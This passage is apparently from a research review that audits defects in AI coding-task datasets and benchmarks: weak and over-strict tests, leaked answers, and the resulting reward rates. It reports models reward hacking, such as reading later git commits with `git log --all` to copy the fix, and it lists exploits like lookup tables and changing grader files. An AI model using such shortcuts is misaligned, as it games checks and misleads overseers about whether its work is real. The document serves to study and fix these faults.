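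Badertdinov and colleagues also released a larger collection of more than 120,000 tasks, which they describe as less reliable than their main one. A model wrote the task statements from code changes and their descriptions. To measure how often this method leaks answers, the team used it to generate 509 statements for code changes in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, then had a model compare them with the benchmark's own statements. The model flagged 117 (23.0%) as revealing some detail of the implementation and 12 (2.4%) as explicitly giving away the solution.

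For R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues did test wrong patches, but not against the tests that give the training reward. They had trained a model to write tests that would help choose the best of 26 attempts at a SWE-bench Verified problem. To see whether a test t could do this, they compared the best result among the correct patches with the best result among the incorrect ones:

distinguishes(t) = 1 if max Pass(incorrect, t) ≠ max Pass(correct, t), and 0 otherwise.

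Pass is 1 if a patch passes the test and 0 if it fails. If at least one correct patch and one incorrect patch pass, the maximum is 1 for both groups and the test does not help distinguish them. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if an incorrect patch passes and every correct patch fails. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for some problems.

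These results show that model-written tests can be unreliable for deciding whether a patch is correct. They don't give a defect rate for R2E-Gym, because they come from different tests on different problems. R2E-Gym's own tests passed the fail-to-pass check but were not run against wrong or alternative patches, which is why the Pillow test could remain in the dataset. R2E-Gym's share of over-strict tests is low, at 8.0%, possibly because the model that wrote the problem statements had seen the failing tests.

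### How Scale-SWE makes and checks its tasks

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale-SWE, a dataset built from pull requests, which are code changes that developers submit for review. The team started with 6 million pull requests from about 23,000 Python repositories. Language models rejected unsuitable repositories and trivial changes, leaving about 1 million pull requests. The finished dataset has 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories.

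Three agents (language models that can run commands) carried out most of the remaining steps. The first installed the software for at most ten pull requests per repository. The other pull requests were tested in the nearest installation and discarded if their tests failed. The second agent wrote tests, and the third, which used Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the statement.

The Arctic-SWE paper attributes the Scale-SWE tests to human developers in one place, where it describes a single test per task, and to the test-writing agent in another. Both attributions are partly right. According to the Scale-SWE paper, a task uses the developers' fail-to-pass tests where they exist and the agent's tests where they do not. The median task has two fail-to-pass tests and the average is 5.7, so a single test is not typical. Neither paper reports how many tasks use each source, so readers cannot tell whether developers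 or the agent wrote most of the weak tests.

The agent had to write two to ten tests that failed before the code change and passed after it. The tests could not call newly added functions directly, only through the library's existing public functions. This rule makes over-strict tests less likely, because a solver cannot guess a new function's name. But it does not apply to developers' tests, which may call any function the developer added.

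The statement writer was supposed to solve that problem. It was given the tests, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues write that it had to mention any new function the tests require. But under its printed instructions, it may not name internal functions unless the pull request's description already does. A statement that follows this rule can leave out a function that a developer's test requires, which may explain some of the 18.1% of tasks with over-strict tests. When the description is empty or vague, the model must also "hallucinate the likely error message" from the code change, so a solver could receive a report of an error that never occurs.

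Writing statements from tests seems to reduce omissions, since Scale-SWE's accepted tasks needed the fewest rewrites. But it doesn't fix weak tests, because a statement can describe every requirement in the tests while the tests still accept a patch that ignores part of the statement. Scale-SWE has the highest share of weak tests among the three collections.

In a final manual check, four doctoral students examined 100 random tasks and judged 94 valid, meaning that the environment, tests and statement were all correct. The defect rate was 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 12.5%. The Arctic-SWE judge found a fault in 64% of the Scale-SWE tasks it examined, more than ten times the rate in the manual check.

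Chance cannot explain this difference. The 10,909 tasks in the Arctic-SWE audit are about a ninth of the collection and may not be typical. The students may have missed many weak tests, which are hard to find by reading, and some of the judge's verdicts may be too severe. A useful next step would be to show the students the judge's passing patches and ask whether each one really is wrong.

A repository's history can leak the answer to a task, and neither the fail-to-pass check nor the trial patches reveal this. Most of the containers that Liu and colleagues used held a full copy of the project, including later commits, so a model can find the real fix with one command, `git log --all`, without internet access. In a training run on tasks with this leak, the share of attempts that used git to look at later commits rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Liu and colleagues deleted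 the history before their main training runs. Scale-SWE supplies commands that remove it when the container starts, so tasks are protected only if the trainer runs them.

### Repairing statements and tests

The judge could repair the 1,233 underspecified statements by adding missing behavior, but could not change the tests or the reference patch. It had to describe what should happen without explaining how to achieve it. For Cookiecutter, the judge extended the requirement to any failure after project creation has begun. The team rejected two other rewrites because they left out part of the original statement. No second model reviewed the rest, so some may reveal too much or still omit a requirement.

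Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the 5,351 tasks with weak tests. They asked the same model to write stricter tests and told it that every new check must follow from the statement or from the software's established public behavior. This produced accepted repairs for 4,909 tasks (91.7%). The model now rated the tests for another 281 as adequate. The remaining 161 kept their original tests, mostly because those tests no longer gave the expected results when the repair began.

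Many repairs were small. One original test contained the line `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, apparently meant to check that a list of access rules has one entry. The second argument of `assertTrue` is only a message to show on failure, so the line accepts any non-empty list. The repaired test compares the list with the exact expected value. But in 114 of the accepted repairs, the model added a test that never became part of the reward, so those repairs may have changed nothing.

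The 91.7% success rate is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the team accepted a repair if the new tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch. The weak tests had already satisfied this same fail-to-pass check.

The team later added the stricter condition that any wrong patch earning full reward under the old tests must earn nothing under the new ones. It had tried this on only 20 tasks when it published. One of the successful tasks was to make doccmd, a program that runs commands on code examples in documentation, start accepting whole folders. A wrong patch searched folders only for files ending in `.md` or `.rst`, ignoring the user's own list of file types, but it passed the old tests. It failed the new tests, which set up a different file type and excluded `.rst`.

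Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its researchers then inspected every task, found that 53 (10.6%) had new tests tied to details of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. At the same rate, about 520 of the 4,909 repaired tasks would now reject some correct patches. The instructions from Liu and colleagues may have kept the number lower, but the team reports no similar inspection, and running the reference patch would not reveal the problem because it passes these tests.

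## Defect rates in human-written coding tasks

A high defect rate in generated tasks is hard to interpret without knowing how often human-written tasks have the same faults. The most thorough audit of human-written training tasks covers SWE-Gym. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced SWE-Gym as the first public training environment to combine real GitHub issues with installed software and runnable tests.

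### How the auditors judged SWE-Gym

Zhang and colleagues first dropped 173 of the 2,438 tasks as duplicates or unusable, leaving 2,265 to audit. Before the models judged the tests, they excluded another 264 tasks because the reference patch failed, test results varied between runs, the task statement was empty or misleading, or human annotators had labelled the original fix defective. This left 2,001 tasks.

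The two models that rated the assertions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, saw the statement, the tests, the reference patch and related code, but not how often any model solved the task. When either model flagged an assertion as possibly over-strict, each wrote a fix that differed from the reference in the suspect detail and ran the tests on it. On 374 tasks, mostly because their judgments conflicted or were uncertain, the models also reviewed and debated each other's fixes. The debates cleared 171 of these tasks.

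For about four fifths of the tasks with over-strict tests, only the model that wrote the rejected fix judged whether that fix reflected a fair reading of the statement. This is less worrying because the two models' separate fixes failed the same test in 810 tasks, and 98.3% of all fixes broke nothing that had worked before.

### What the over-strict tests demanded

The 1,091 tasks with over-strict tests are 55% of those judged, or 48% counting only the verdicts that both models upheld. About half of the verdicts involve behavior that the issue does not ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth, and a task can have several causes.

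Two tasks from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, are typical. One issue is a request to paginate the results of a function that lists accounts, but a test also requires pagination in a second function that does not appear in the issue. The other issue is a report that removing a nonexistent permission raises no error. The test requires both the right error type and the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which nobody could work out from the issue.

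Some cases are harder to decide, such as an issue for the medical imaging library MONAI about a function that mishandles "a numpy array with 0 dims". The issue traces the fault to a second function and demonstrates the fault with the integer 2. The test also passes an integer to the first function, so a fix that handles only arrays fails. One model judged integers to be outside the scope of the issue, while the other judged that a fix that leaves them broken misses the cause given in the issue.

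### Checks on the verdicts

Two authors reviewed 105 items without seeing the models' verdicts. As a control, the items included 30 assertions from tasks the audit had kept, chosen because the small model's failed patches failed them most often. One reviewer found 3 of the 30 that neither the statement nor the repository settled, and the other found 1.

Both reviewers confirmed 33 of 45 flagged assertions. If the same share of all the verdicts were right, the rate of over-strict tests would be about 40% instead of 55%. That is probably too low, because most over-strict tests are in tasks the small model never solves, and the reviewers confirmed all 8 assertions from those tasks, compared with 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solves. With only 8 assertions, however, the 95% interval for the share confirmed in never-solved tasks is 68% to 100%.

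The auditors also looked for faults they had missed. They took 79 random tasks that both models had cleared, had the models write alternative fixes anyway, and found over-strict tests in 2. At that rate, about 23 of the 910 cleared tasks would be faulty. If the rate were 8.8%, the top of the 95% interval, the overall fault rate would rise only from 55% to 59%.

In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) had two annotators compare the issue in each of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks with the code change that resolved it, using the developers' discussions as evidence. The annotators found a mismatch in 1,080 tasks (44.3%), with a kappa of 0.91 between them. The most common kinds of mismatch were changes that went beyond the issue (17.6% of tasks), tests for exact text that the issue does not give (15.9%), and issues that someone completed or revised in later discussion (14.0%).

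These three patterns resemble over-strict tests and underspecified statements. Using models, Zhang and colleagues found over-strict tests in 82% of the 726 tasks that the annotators had marked with at least one of these patterns, and in 37% (about 425) of the 1,149 other labelled tasks. The model results often match the annotators' labels. Some of the 425 unmatched cases are probably real faults that the annotators missed, because they labelled each task as a whole while the models considered every assertion. Others may be false alarms.

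### Repairs and the released collection

Claude tried to repair tasks by adding the missing requirements to their statements. Each addition had to pass other checks that it corresponded to a flagged assertion and did not reveal the solution, and the repaired task went through the audit again. Of 588 attempts, 184 succeeded.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Kept with the original statement | 903 |
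| Kept with a repaired statement | 184 |
| Removed because no change to the statement could repair the task | 471 |
| Removed after a failed repair | 404 |
| Removed without a repair attempt because the small model always solves the task | 39 |
| Total | 2,001 |

The last count comes from subtracting published figures. Many of the 471 tasks had tests that used private functions or internal modules, so the task statement would have had to describe the internal design of the reference patch.

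The successful repairs support the verdicts. The small model attempted each of 154 repaired tasks eight times before the repair and eight times after it, and solved the task 2.1 more times on average after the repair. On 92 unchanged tasks that the team measured twice, the average change was zero. In the moto task about permissions, adding the required error message raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

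The 1,087 surviving tasks form SWE-Gym-Verified. People checked only a sample of the verdicts, despite the dataset's name. The release flags 53 tasks whose issue contains the full solution or whose tests seem unrelated to the issue. Models trained on a sample of the released tasks scored higher on held-out benchmarks than models trained on original tasks.

### Wrong patches that passed

The audit removed tasks for over-strict tests but not for weak ones. Of the small model's 1,854 passing patches, 26.1% were demonstrably wrong, about 37% were labelled correct by both models, and the other 37.3% remain undetermined. These include 172 patches that both models considered incorrect but could not prove wrong with a script.

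A script counted as proof only if the original code and the reference patch gave the same output and the patch under review gave a different one. This criterion catches patches that break working behavior but misses those that fix only part of the reported problem, so the 26.1% figure may be far too low. It may also include some correct patches. Two human reviewers examined 15 patches that the audit had confirmed as wrong, and one judged 10 of them incorrect while the other judged 12 incorrect.

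*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where strengthened tests rejected 19.78% of previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The similarity may be a coincidence, because those agents are much stronger than a 9-billion-parameter model and the new tests can expose incomplete fixes as well as damage.

### Tasks that models never solve

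Over-strict tests are more common among the tasks that the small model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed in all eight attempts. The 512 original tasks that Zhang and colleagues drew for training include 77 of these. Of the 77, 57 (74%) had over-strict tests that the team could not repair, compared with 85 (20%) of the 435 tasks that the model solved in some attempts but not all. Including the repaired tasks raises the shares to 83% and 28%.

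Among tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, the shares are still 62% and 12%, so test count alone does not explain the pattern, even though a task with many tests is both harder to pass and more likely to contain an over-strict assertion. Human annotations show the same contrast without relying on the models' verdicts. In the larger pool from which the 512 tasks came, annotators had marked 61% of the never-solved tasks and 21% of the others. The team also gave the small model 16 more attempts and a larger budget at the pool's never-solved tasks. Of the tasks it still could not solve, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those it now solved at least once.

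Other researchers found the same pattern in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 human-written tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes an audit in which two models read each task's statement and tests. Wang and colleagues read the tasks themselves.

| Tasks | Solver | Fault | Rate if never solved | Rate if solved more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, sample of 512 | one small model, eight attempts | over-strict tests, not repaired | 74% | 20% (solved in one to seven attempts) |
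| SWE-bench Verified | 30 leading submissions | over-strict tests | 85% | 5% (solved by at least 90% of submissions) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 131 agents | issue and code change do not match | 41.2% | 5.7% (solved by more than 100 agents) |

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) used a model to judge the quality of tasks in the training collection SWE-rebench. The judge rated many more tasks as low quality among those that a Qwen3 model never solved. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or task statement of 59.4% of them.

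A zero pass rate is therefore a useful warning, but it can't replace an audit. Some never-solved tasks are sound but too hard for the model. Dropping all 77 never-solved tasks from the SWE-Gym sample would remove 57 flawed tasks and leave the 85 tasks that the model sometimes solves.

A model can pass an over-strict test by happening to make the same choice as the original developers, or by remembering their work. OpenAI describes 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although they seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement does not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was repairing.

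### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be a harder and cleaner successor to SWE-bench Verified, and people added explicit requirements and interface descriptions to its issues. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Agents that could run the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classified 249 as broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

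Auditors disagree about how common weak tests are. OpenAI's engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while its agents did so in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks, describes weak tests as the most common fault. In a more serious example from the post, developers of the program flipt had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark copied the tests from that change, so they reject an operator that works correctly.

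In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89, or 66% in total. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the faults that two audits had flagged. For each corrected task statement, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text. They kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

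| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the statement omits | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Statement gives away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Statement contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the grading program or container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 66% is not comparable with OpenAI's 30% because more than half of the 480 tasks are in the row for the grading program or container. In 223 of these, the only specific change was to grading files. For example, some scripts ran a whole repository's tests when only a few decided the grade. The first four rows, which correspond most closely to OpenAI's categories, contain 212 tasks, or 29%. The close match with OpenAI's figure may be partly luck. Of the 119 repairs for missing requirements, 94 came from a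 final review of the whole benchmark and 25 from faults that the audits had flagged.

The rebuild also provides more evidence that flawed statements can make tasks unsolvable. In one task, a program must list the applications on a Mac. The test checks for the name "Sample", but the statement led models to report "Sample.app". No model configuration had solved the task, but all five systems the team examined solved it once the statement included an instruction to remove the extension. Each of the 642 tasks in the rebuilt benchmark was solved by at least one frontier model, but no model solved all of them.

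### Comparing human-written and generated tasks

Human-written coding tasks can have every defect found in generated ones, so human authorship does not guarantee a sound reward. Developers write tests to confirm a change they have already made, often after a long discussion, not to grade solutions from someone who has seen only the first message of that discussion.

The published rates don't show whether generated tasks are better or worse than human-written ones, because they depend so much on how the auditors worked. Even for the same tasks, different auditors report very different rates. SWE-Gym's 55% is far above the 3% of *QUEST* scoring scripts that annotators found faulty, but well below the 92% of TMax tasks that GPT 5.6 Sol did not label clean.

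Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research group's evaluation method, gives the lowest estimate for SWE-bench Verified. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) adds another figure for SWE-Bench Pro. It used a model to score each task's tests from 0 to 100, checked the results by hand, and rejected tasks that scored below 80.

| Benchmark | Auditor | Fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI | any error | 5–10% |
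| SWE-bench Verified | Wang and colleagues | issue and code change do not match | 13.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | serious fault, in a review of 138 often-failed tasks | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified | *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | over-strict tests | 23% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | broken task | 27% (agents), 34% (engineers) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | over-strict tests | 35% |
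| SWE-Bench Pro | *SWEPatchTest* | test quality score below 80 | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Dan and colleagues | any specific repair, or removal | 66% |

The 16% figure is the 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI's engineers found divided by all 500 tasks, so the 362 tasks they did not review are counted as sound.

The measured defect rate also depends on how serious a fault must be to count. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 5,041 tasks from 24 coding benchmarks. The model flagged a major fault in 14.1% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 14.2%, so counting minor faults doubles the rate.

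The datasets also differ in how they screen tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three rating each task. OpenAI rejected a task if any of the three reported a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3%. SWE-Gym had no such screening. Wang and colleagues applied the same categories of mismatch to both collections and found a mismatch in 44.3% of SWE-Gym tasks and 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Tests that required exact text the task didn't state affected 15.9% of SWE-Gym tasks but only 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Defective original fixes were about equally common, at 6.2% and 6.0%, probably because a reader can recognize them only from the project's later history.

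A fair comparison of human-written and generated tasks would use the same auditor and the same admission rules for both. The Arctic-SWE audit used one judge for three collections, and it found over-strict tests more often in SWE-rebench V2, where people wrote the statements, than in R2E-Gym or Scale-SWE, where a model that had seen the tests wrote them. People usually write issues before the tests exist. But the three collections also use different repositories and filters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of authorship. An auditor could isolate that effect by pairing each code change with both its original issue and a model-written statement, then judging both against the same tests.

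## Rewarded solutions and failed attempts re-examined

Auditors can examine models' attempts at released tasks, in addition to writing wrong patches of their own. Researchers have re-examined several thousand such attempts.

The defects a study can find depend on which attempts it re-examines. Re-examining rewarded attempts can uncover leaked answers and weak tests that accept too much, but not unsolvable tasks, since no attempt at those earns the reward. Missing files and over-strict tests can be found from failed attempts, but weak tests cannot.

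### Accepted patches compared with the reference

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran accepted patches for SWE-smith and R2E-Gym tasks side by side with the reference patch. The SWE-smith patches come from 5,016 recorded attempts that served as training data for a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The comparison, in the paper's November 2026 revision, has four steps:

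1. A script sets aside patches whose changed lines match the reference.
2. A model writes inputs for the changed code and marks those that the task statement covers.
3. A script runs the patched code and the reference on each input and compares the results.
4. Models review the patches that behaved differently on a covered input and decide which are wrong fixes.

In the invented customer-orders task, a second file of orders would be a covered input and could expose the program that counts orders instead of adding up the amounts.

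Of 873 SWE-smith patches, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the reference on a case the statement describes, as did 81 of 485 R2E-Gym patches (16.7%). The reviewing models judged far fewer to be wrong fixes.

| Source of the accepted patches | Patches compared | Judged wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60 (6.9%) | 5.4% to 8.7% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 26 (5.4%) | 3.7% to 7.7% |
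| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 9 (2.3%) | 1.2% to 4.4% |

About two thirds of the differing patches in the first two rows thus survived review. A difference may concern something the statement leaves open, or an unrequested side effect of the reference patch. People find these cases hard to decide too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes PatchDiff, an earlier project that compared 877 accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified with their references and found suspicious differences in 260. Reviewers manually checked 77 patches and called 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

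In 15 cases, the reference itself was in doubt because it disagreed with the statement, so a patch could follow the statement and still differ from the reference. Such conflicts can easily arise in SWE-smith, where a model wrote the statements.

The rate also depends on the reviewer. Three model reviews of the SWE-smith patches gave rates from 6.4% to 10.5%, or about 56 to 92 wrong patches. That range is wider than the sampling interval in the table. No person labelled these patches, and all the reviewing models belong to the Claude family, so they may share mistakes. In the SWE-Gym audit, one human reviewer upheld only 10 of 15 such verdicts and the other upheld 12. If the SWE-smith verdicts were right as often, the 6.9% rate would fall to between 4.6% and 5.5%. But the inputs can miss a real difference, which would make the true rate higher.

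In a second pass over the remaining SWE-smith attempts, Rajan found another 264 wrong fixes, for a total of 324, or 6.5% of the 5,016 attempts. For 92 of the 264, the recording ended before the model submitted anything, so Rajan rebuilt the patch from the recorded edits. For 290 of the 324 wrong fixes, a model then wrote a new test that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails. These tests prove that the two programs behave differently, but whether the problem statement requires the reference's behavior is still the models' judgment.

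The figure for Open-SWE-Traces, a collection of recorded attempts that NVIDIA released in October 2026, concerns mined tasks. The audit sampled 400 rewarded attempts from the collection, each at a different Python task from SWE-rebench V2, and the comparison gave a result for 384 of them. Seven of the nine wrong patches fixed only part of the problem or broke something else. One of these was meant to correct a program that draws random samples, but on the example in the task statement, the patched program still returned the first items in their original order. The other two did not address the issue at all. They passed because the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same code change.

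The 2.3% is a minimum. The audit counted a patch as wrong only if two models and a stricter third review agreed. Another eight patches failed with only one of the two models and received no further review. If all eight were wrong, the rate would be 4.4%. The audit also left out 164 patches that differed from the reference only on cases outside the statement.

Shorter exercises give a similar result. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that 8.8% of rewarded attempts in a training run on MBPP programming problems failed a stricter set of tests. It found that only about 48% of those attempts, or roughly 4% of all rewarded attempts, contained verifiably wrong code.

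### Why the model that made the attempts matters

These rates are far below the 26% of passing SWE-Gym patches that Zhang and colleagues showed to be wrong. Better tests could explain some of the gap, but so could a better model. Suppose that a model solves a share a of its tasks, and that the tests accept every correct patch and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted patches that are wrong is then

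f(1 − a) / [a + f(1 − a)].

If the tests accept 5% of wrong patches, a model that solves 60% of tasks will have 600 correct and 20 wrong patches accepted in 1,000 attempts, so 3.2% of its accepted patches are wrong. With the same tests, a model that solves 20% of tasks will have 200 correct and 40 wrong patches accepted, so 16.7% are wrong. The small model that produced the SWE-Gym patches presumably submitted many more wrong patches.

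A rate for accepted patches therefore depends on both the model and the tests. It is a poor measure of how many tasks have weak tests, because a task counts only if some attempt happened to contain a mistake that its tests miss.

### One set of tasks, six rates

Rajan also asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests, to measure what the tests would permit. The main sample was 49 tasks from two of the twelve repositories in SWE-bench Verified. The first version of the paper, in June 2026, counted a task as flawed if any of these patches passed. By that criterion, 14 tasks (28.5%) were flawed when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches.

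This count relies on the assumption that a model asked for a wrong patch would write one. Of the 25 patches that passed, five had the same changed lines as the reference and two more behaved identically. One of those two converted a block of memory with `value.tobytes()`, while the reference used `bytes(value)`, which gives the same result. For three of the 14 tasks, every passing patch was in effect the correct fix. Without those three tasks, the rate is 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

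A person also read these patches and judged 11 of them wrong and 7 borderline. One borderline patch made a version check work for "1.14dev", the case in the issue, but not for "1.14rc1", which the reference also handles. If only clearly wrong patches are counted, the number of tasks falls to 8.

The later version repeated the experiment with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the rate rose again.

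| Model that wrote the patches | What counts as a flaw | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | any patch passes | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | a passing patch behaves differently from the reference | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | a human reader also judges the patch clearly wrong | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | the patch differs on a case in the statement | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference | a passing patch behaves differently from the reference | 32.0% |
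| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown 30 lines of the reference | a passing patch behaves differently from the reference | 57.8% |

The highest rate is seven times the lowest, though the tasks and their tests were the same. The last two rows appear to be averages over three runs. In the first run, the better-informed model found a passing patch that differs from the reference for 28 tasks. Over all three runs, it found one for 35 tasks, and did so at least twice for 29 of them, so a single run misses some weak tests. No person read the 179 differing patches by Sonnet 5.5, and some may be valid alternative fixes.

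The 32.0% is the more realistic figure for training, since a model in training isn't given the reference. Sonnet 5.5 reproduced the reference in 28 of its 91 passing patches without being shown it. It may have memorized the published fixes, or the shortest fix may be the obvious one.

The same correction affects the result for R2E-Gym. The first version reported passing patches for 4 of 16 tasks (25%), two from numpy and one each from aiohttp and pandas. The patches no longer exist, so the later labels rely on the model's short descriptions of its own approach. By those descriptions, five of the eight passing patches did the same as the reference, and between two and four tasks could be flawed. With so few tasks, the 95% intervals for two and for four flawed tasks together run from about 3% to 50%. The much larger audit by Liu and colleagues found weak tests in 28% of R2E-Gym tasks, which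 falls within that range and is the better estimate.

### Whether submitted work exploits weak tests

If models benefit from weak tests, they should pass the affected tasks more often. Rajan checked this with the results of 134 models on the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models' pass rate on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had flagged was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult.

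Most of that gap arises because the flagged tasks are mostly the ones that are easier to pass. Sonnet 5.5 had found a passing patch, right or wrong, for only 32 tasks, including all 28 flagged ones. Marking all 32 gives nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. The first version had cited a gap of 14.1 points as confirmation of its audit, but randomly chosen tasks produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The flags became distinguishable from random choices among the tasks with a passing patch only after the three runs were combined (p = 0.014), so there is modest evidence that weak tests raise scores.

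A direct comparison is possible for DeepSWE 1.1, a coding benchmark. Sonnet 5.5 found a wrong passing patch for 9 of its 112 tasks (8.0%) with one or two attempts per task. The audit then examined 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had really submitted:

- 542 behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement.
- Two reviewing models both called 47 of those wrong.
- A stricter review upheld 12, or 0.9% of all the patches.

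The 12 patches involve eight tasks. The audit had left out tasks that were already fixed or excluded, apparently including the nine, so these would be eight more tasks with weak tests. If so, the deliberate search and the review of submitted work found different faults. TestJack, another audit of the same benchmark, rejects 43.5% of passing attempts. It uses different models, attempts and rules for confirming an error, and nobody has applied both methods to the same patches.

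After Dan and colleagues rebuilt the dataset as SWE-Bench Pro V2, Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. For another 35, it found passing patches that the audit could neither clear nor reject. The engineers' trial solutions during that rebuild could reveal tests that reject correct work, but not tests that accept wrong work.

New tests also need checking. When a model wrote stricter tests for the flawed SWE-bench Verified tasks, 65 of 105 (62%) failed on the reference patch. Some called functions incorrectly, and others checked for the opposite of the documented behavior. A second model, acting as judge, often missed such errors. It claimed 92 times that a new test would stop a particular wrong patch, and running the tests settled 61 of those claims. The claim was correct in 31 cases. In 14 the test rejected the reference patch, and in 16 it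 accepted both the reference and the wrong patch. In the run that targeted the patches confirmed earlier, the judge counted seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed one.

### Faults that appeared during training

A team that trains on many collections at once sees both suspiciously good scores and attempts that never finish. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at the company General Reasoning that had 147 environments and used 30,509 of about 2.2 million available tasks. An "environment" here is a collection of tasks together with the software that serves and scores them. The company built most of the environments itself and took the others from public releases.

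The team audited the environments before training and every one to three days during the run, each time using 10,000 to 100,000 recorded sessions. Programs searched the records for scores that should be impossible, large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, sessions lost to errors, and signs that a model had seen an answer. For the three best sessions in each environment, the team reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did.

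The team made 305 fixes in total, across 114 environment repositories. If each environment has its own repository, about 78% of environments needed at least one fix. The team sorted the faults as follows; a repository can appear in several rows.

| Fault | Outcome | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | feedback or error messages revealed answers, grading criteria or hidden test names | 60 |
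| Recoverable solutions | the solution was available in the environment or online, or the grader relied on files the model could change | 14 |
| Delegation | work that was supposed to be new relied on existing software | 15 |
| Lookup tables | a program contained stored outputs for the public cases | 2 |
| Constant-answer floors | one answer for every case earned much of the score | 16 |
| Reward design | reward rose with activity, or passive play earned as much as active play | 11 |
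| Failed sessions | time limits, memory shortages or server faults ended attempts | 49 |
| Model-grader failures | the grading model timed out or gave no verdict | 11 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | wrong references, wrong units or tasks that nobody could pass | 34 |
| Task pools | task lists changed order, or statements were empty | 3 |
| Premature endings | an ungraded input ended the attempt | 24 |
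| Repeated grading | the grader scored later submissions again | 48 |
| Concurrency | several agents interfered with each other's files or grading | 24 |
| Hidden results and false alarms | safeguards blocked honest work, or output limits hid results | 23 |

The first two rows correspond to answer leaks, and the next four mostly to verifiers that give undeserved credit. Many of the others are faults in the serving software, which a dataset audit would not count. They still distort rewards, because a session that crashes and returns a zero gets the same reward as a real failure. The 48 for repeated grading is the number of repositories that adopted a general fix, so it may include some that never had the problem.

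These numbers do not measure the share of tasks with defects, because one leaking message can affect every task in a repository, while a wrong reference may affect only one. Some kinds of fault are also more likely than others to appear in the log. The team examined top scores and crashes closely, but when an over-strict test rejects a correct solution, the result is a zero that looks the same as thousands of others.

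For some of the public collections, the team named the fault it found:

- In TMax-15K, 982 tasks lacked a reference program that they needed. That is 6.7% of the 14,601 original TMax tasks, and more than five times the 177 that the language-model judge of Ivison and colleagues classed as having something missing from the environment.
- R2E-Gym included tasks with empty statements.
- SWE-Gym and SWE-smith left the correct code recoverable from the project's version history.
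- In the coding tasks of a release called MiMo-V2.6, 519 of 2,698 (19%) contained the finished implementation.
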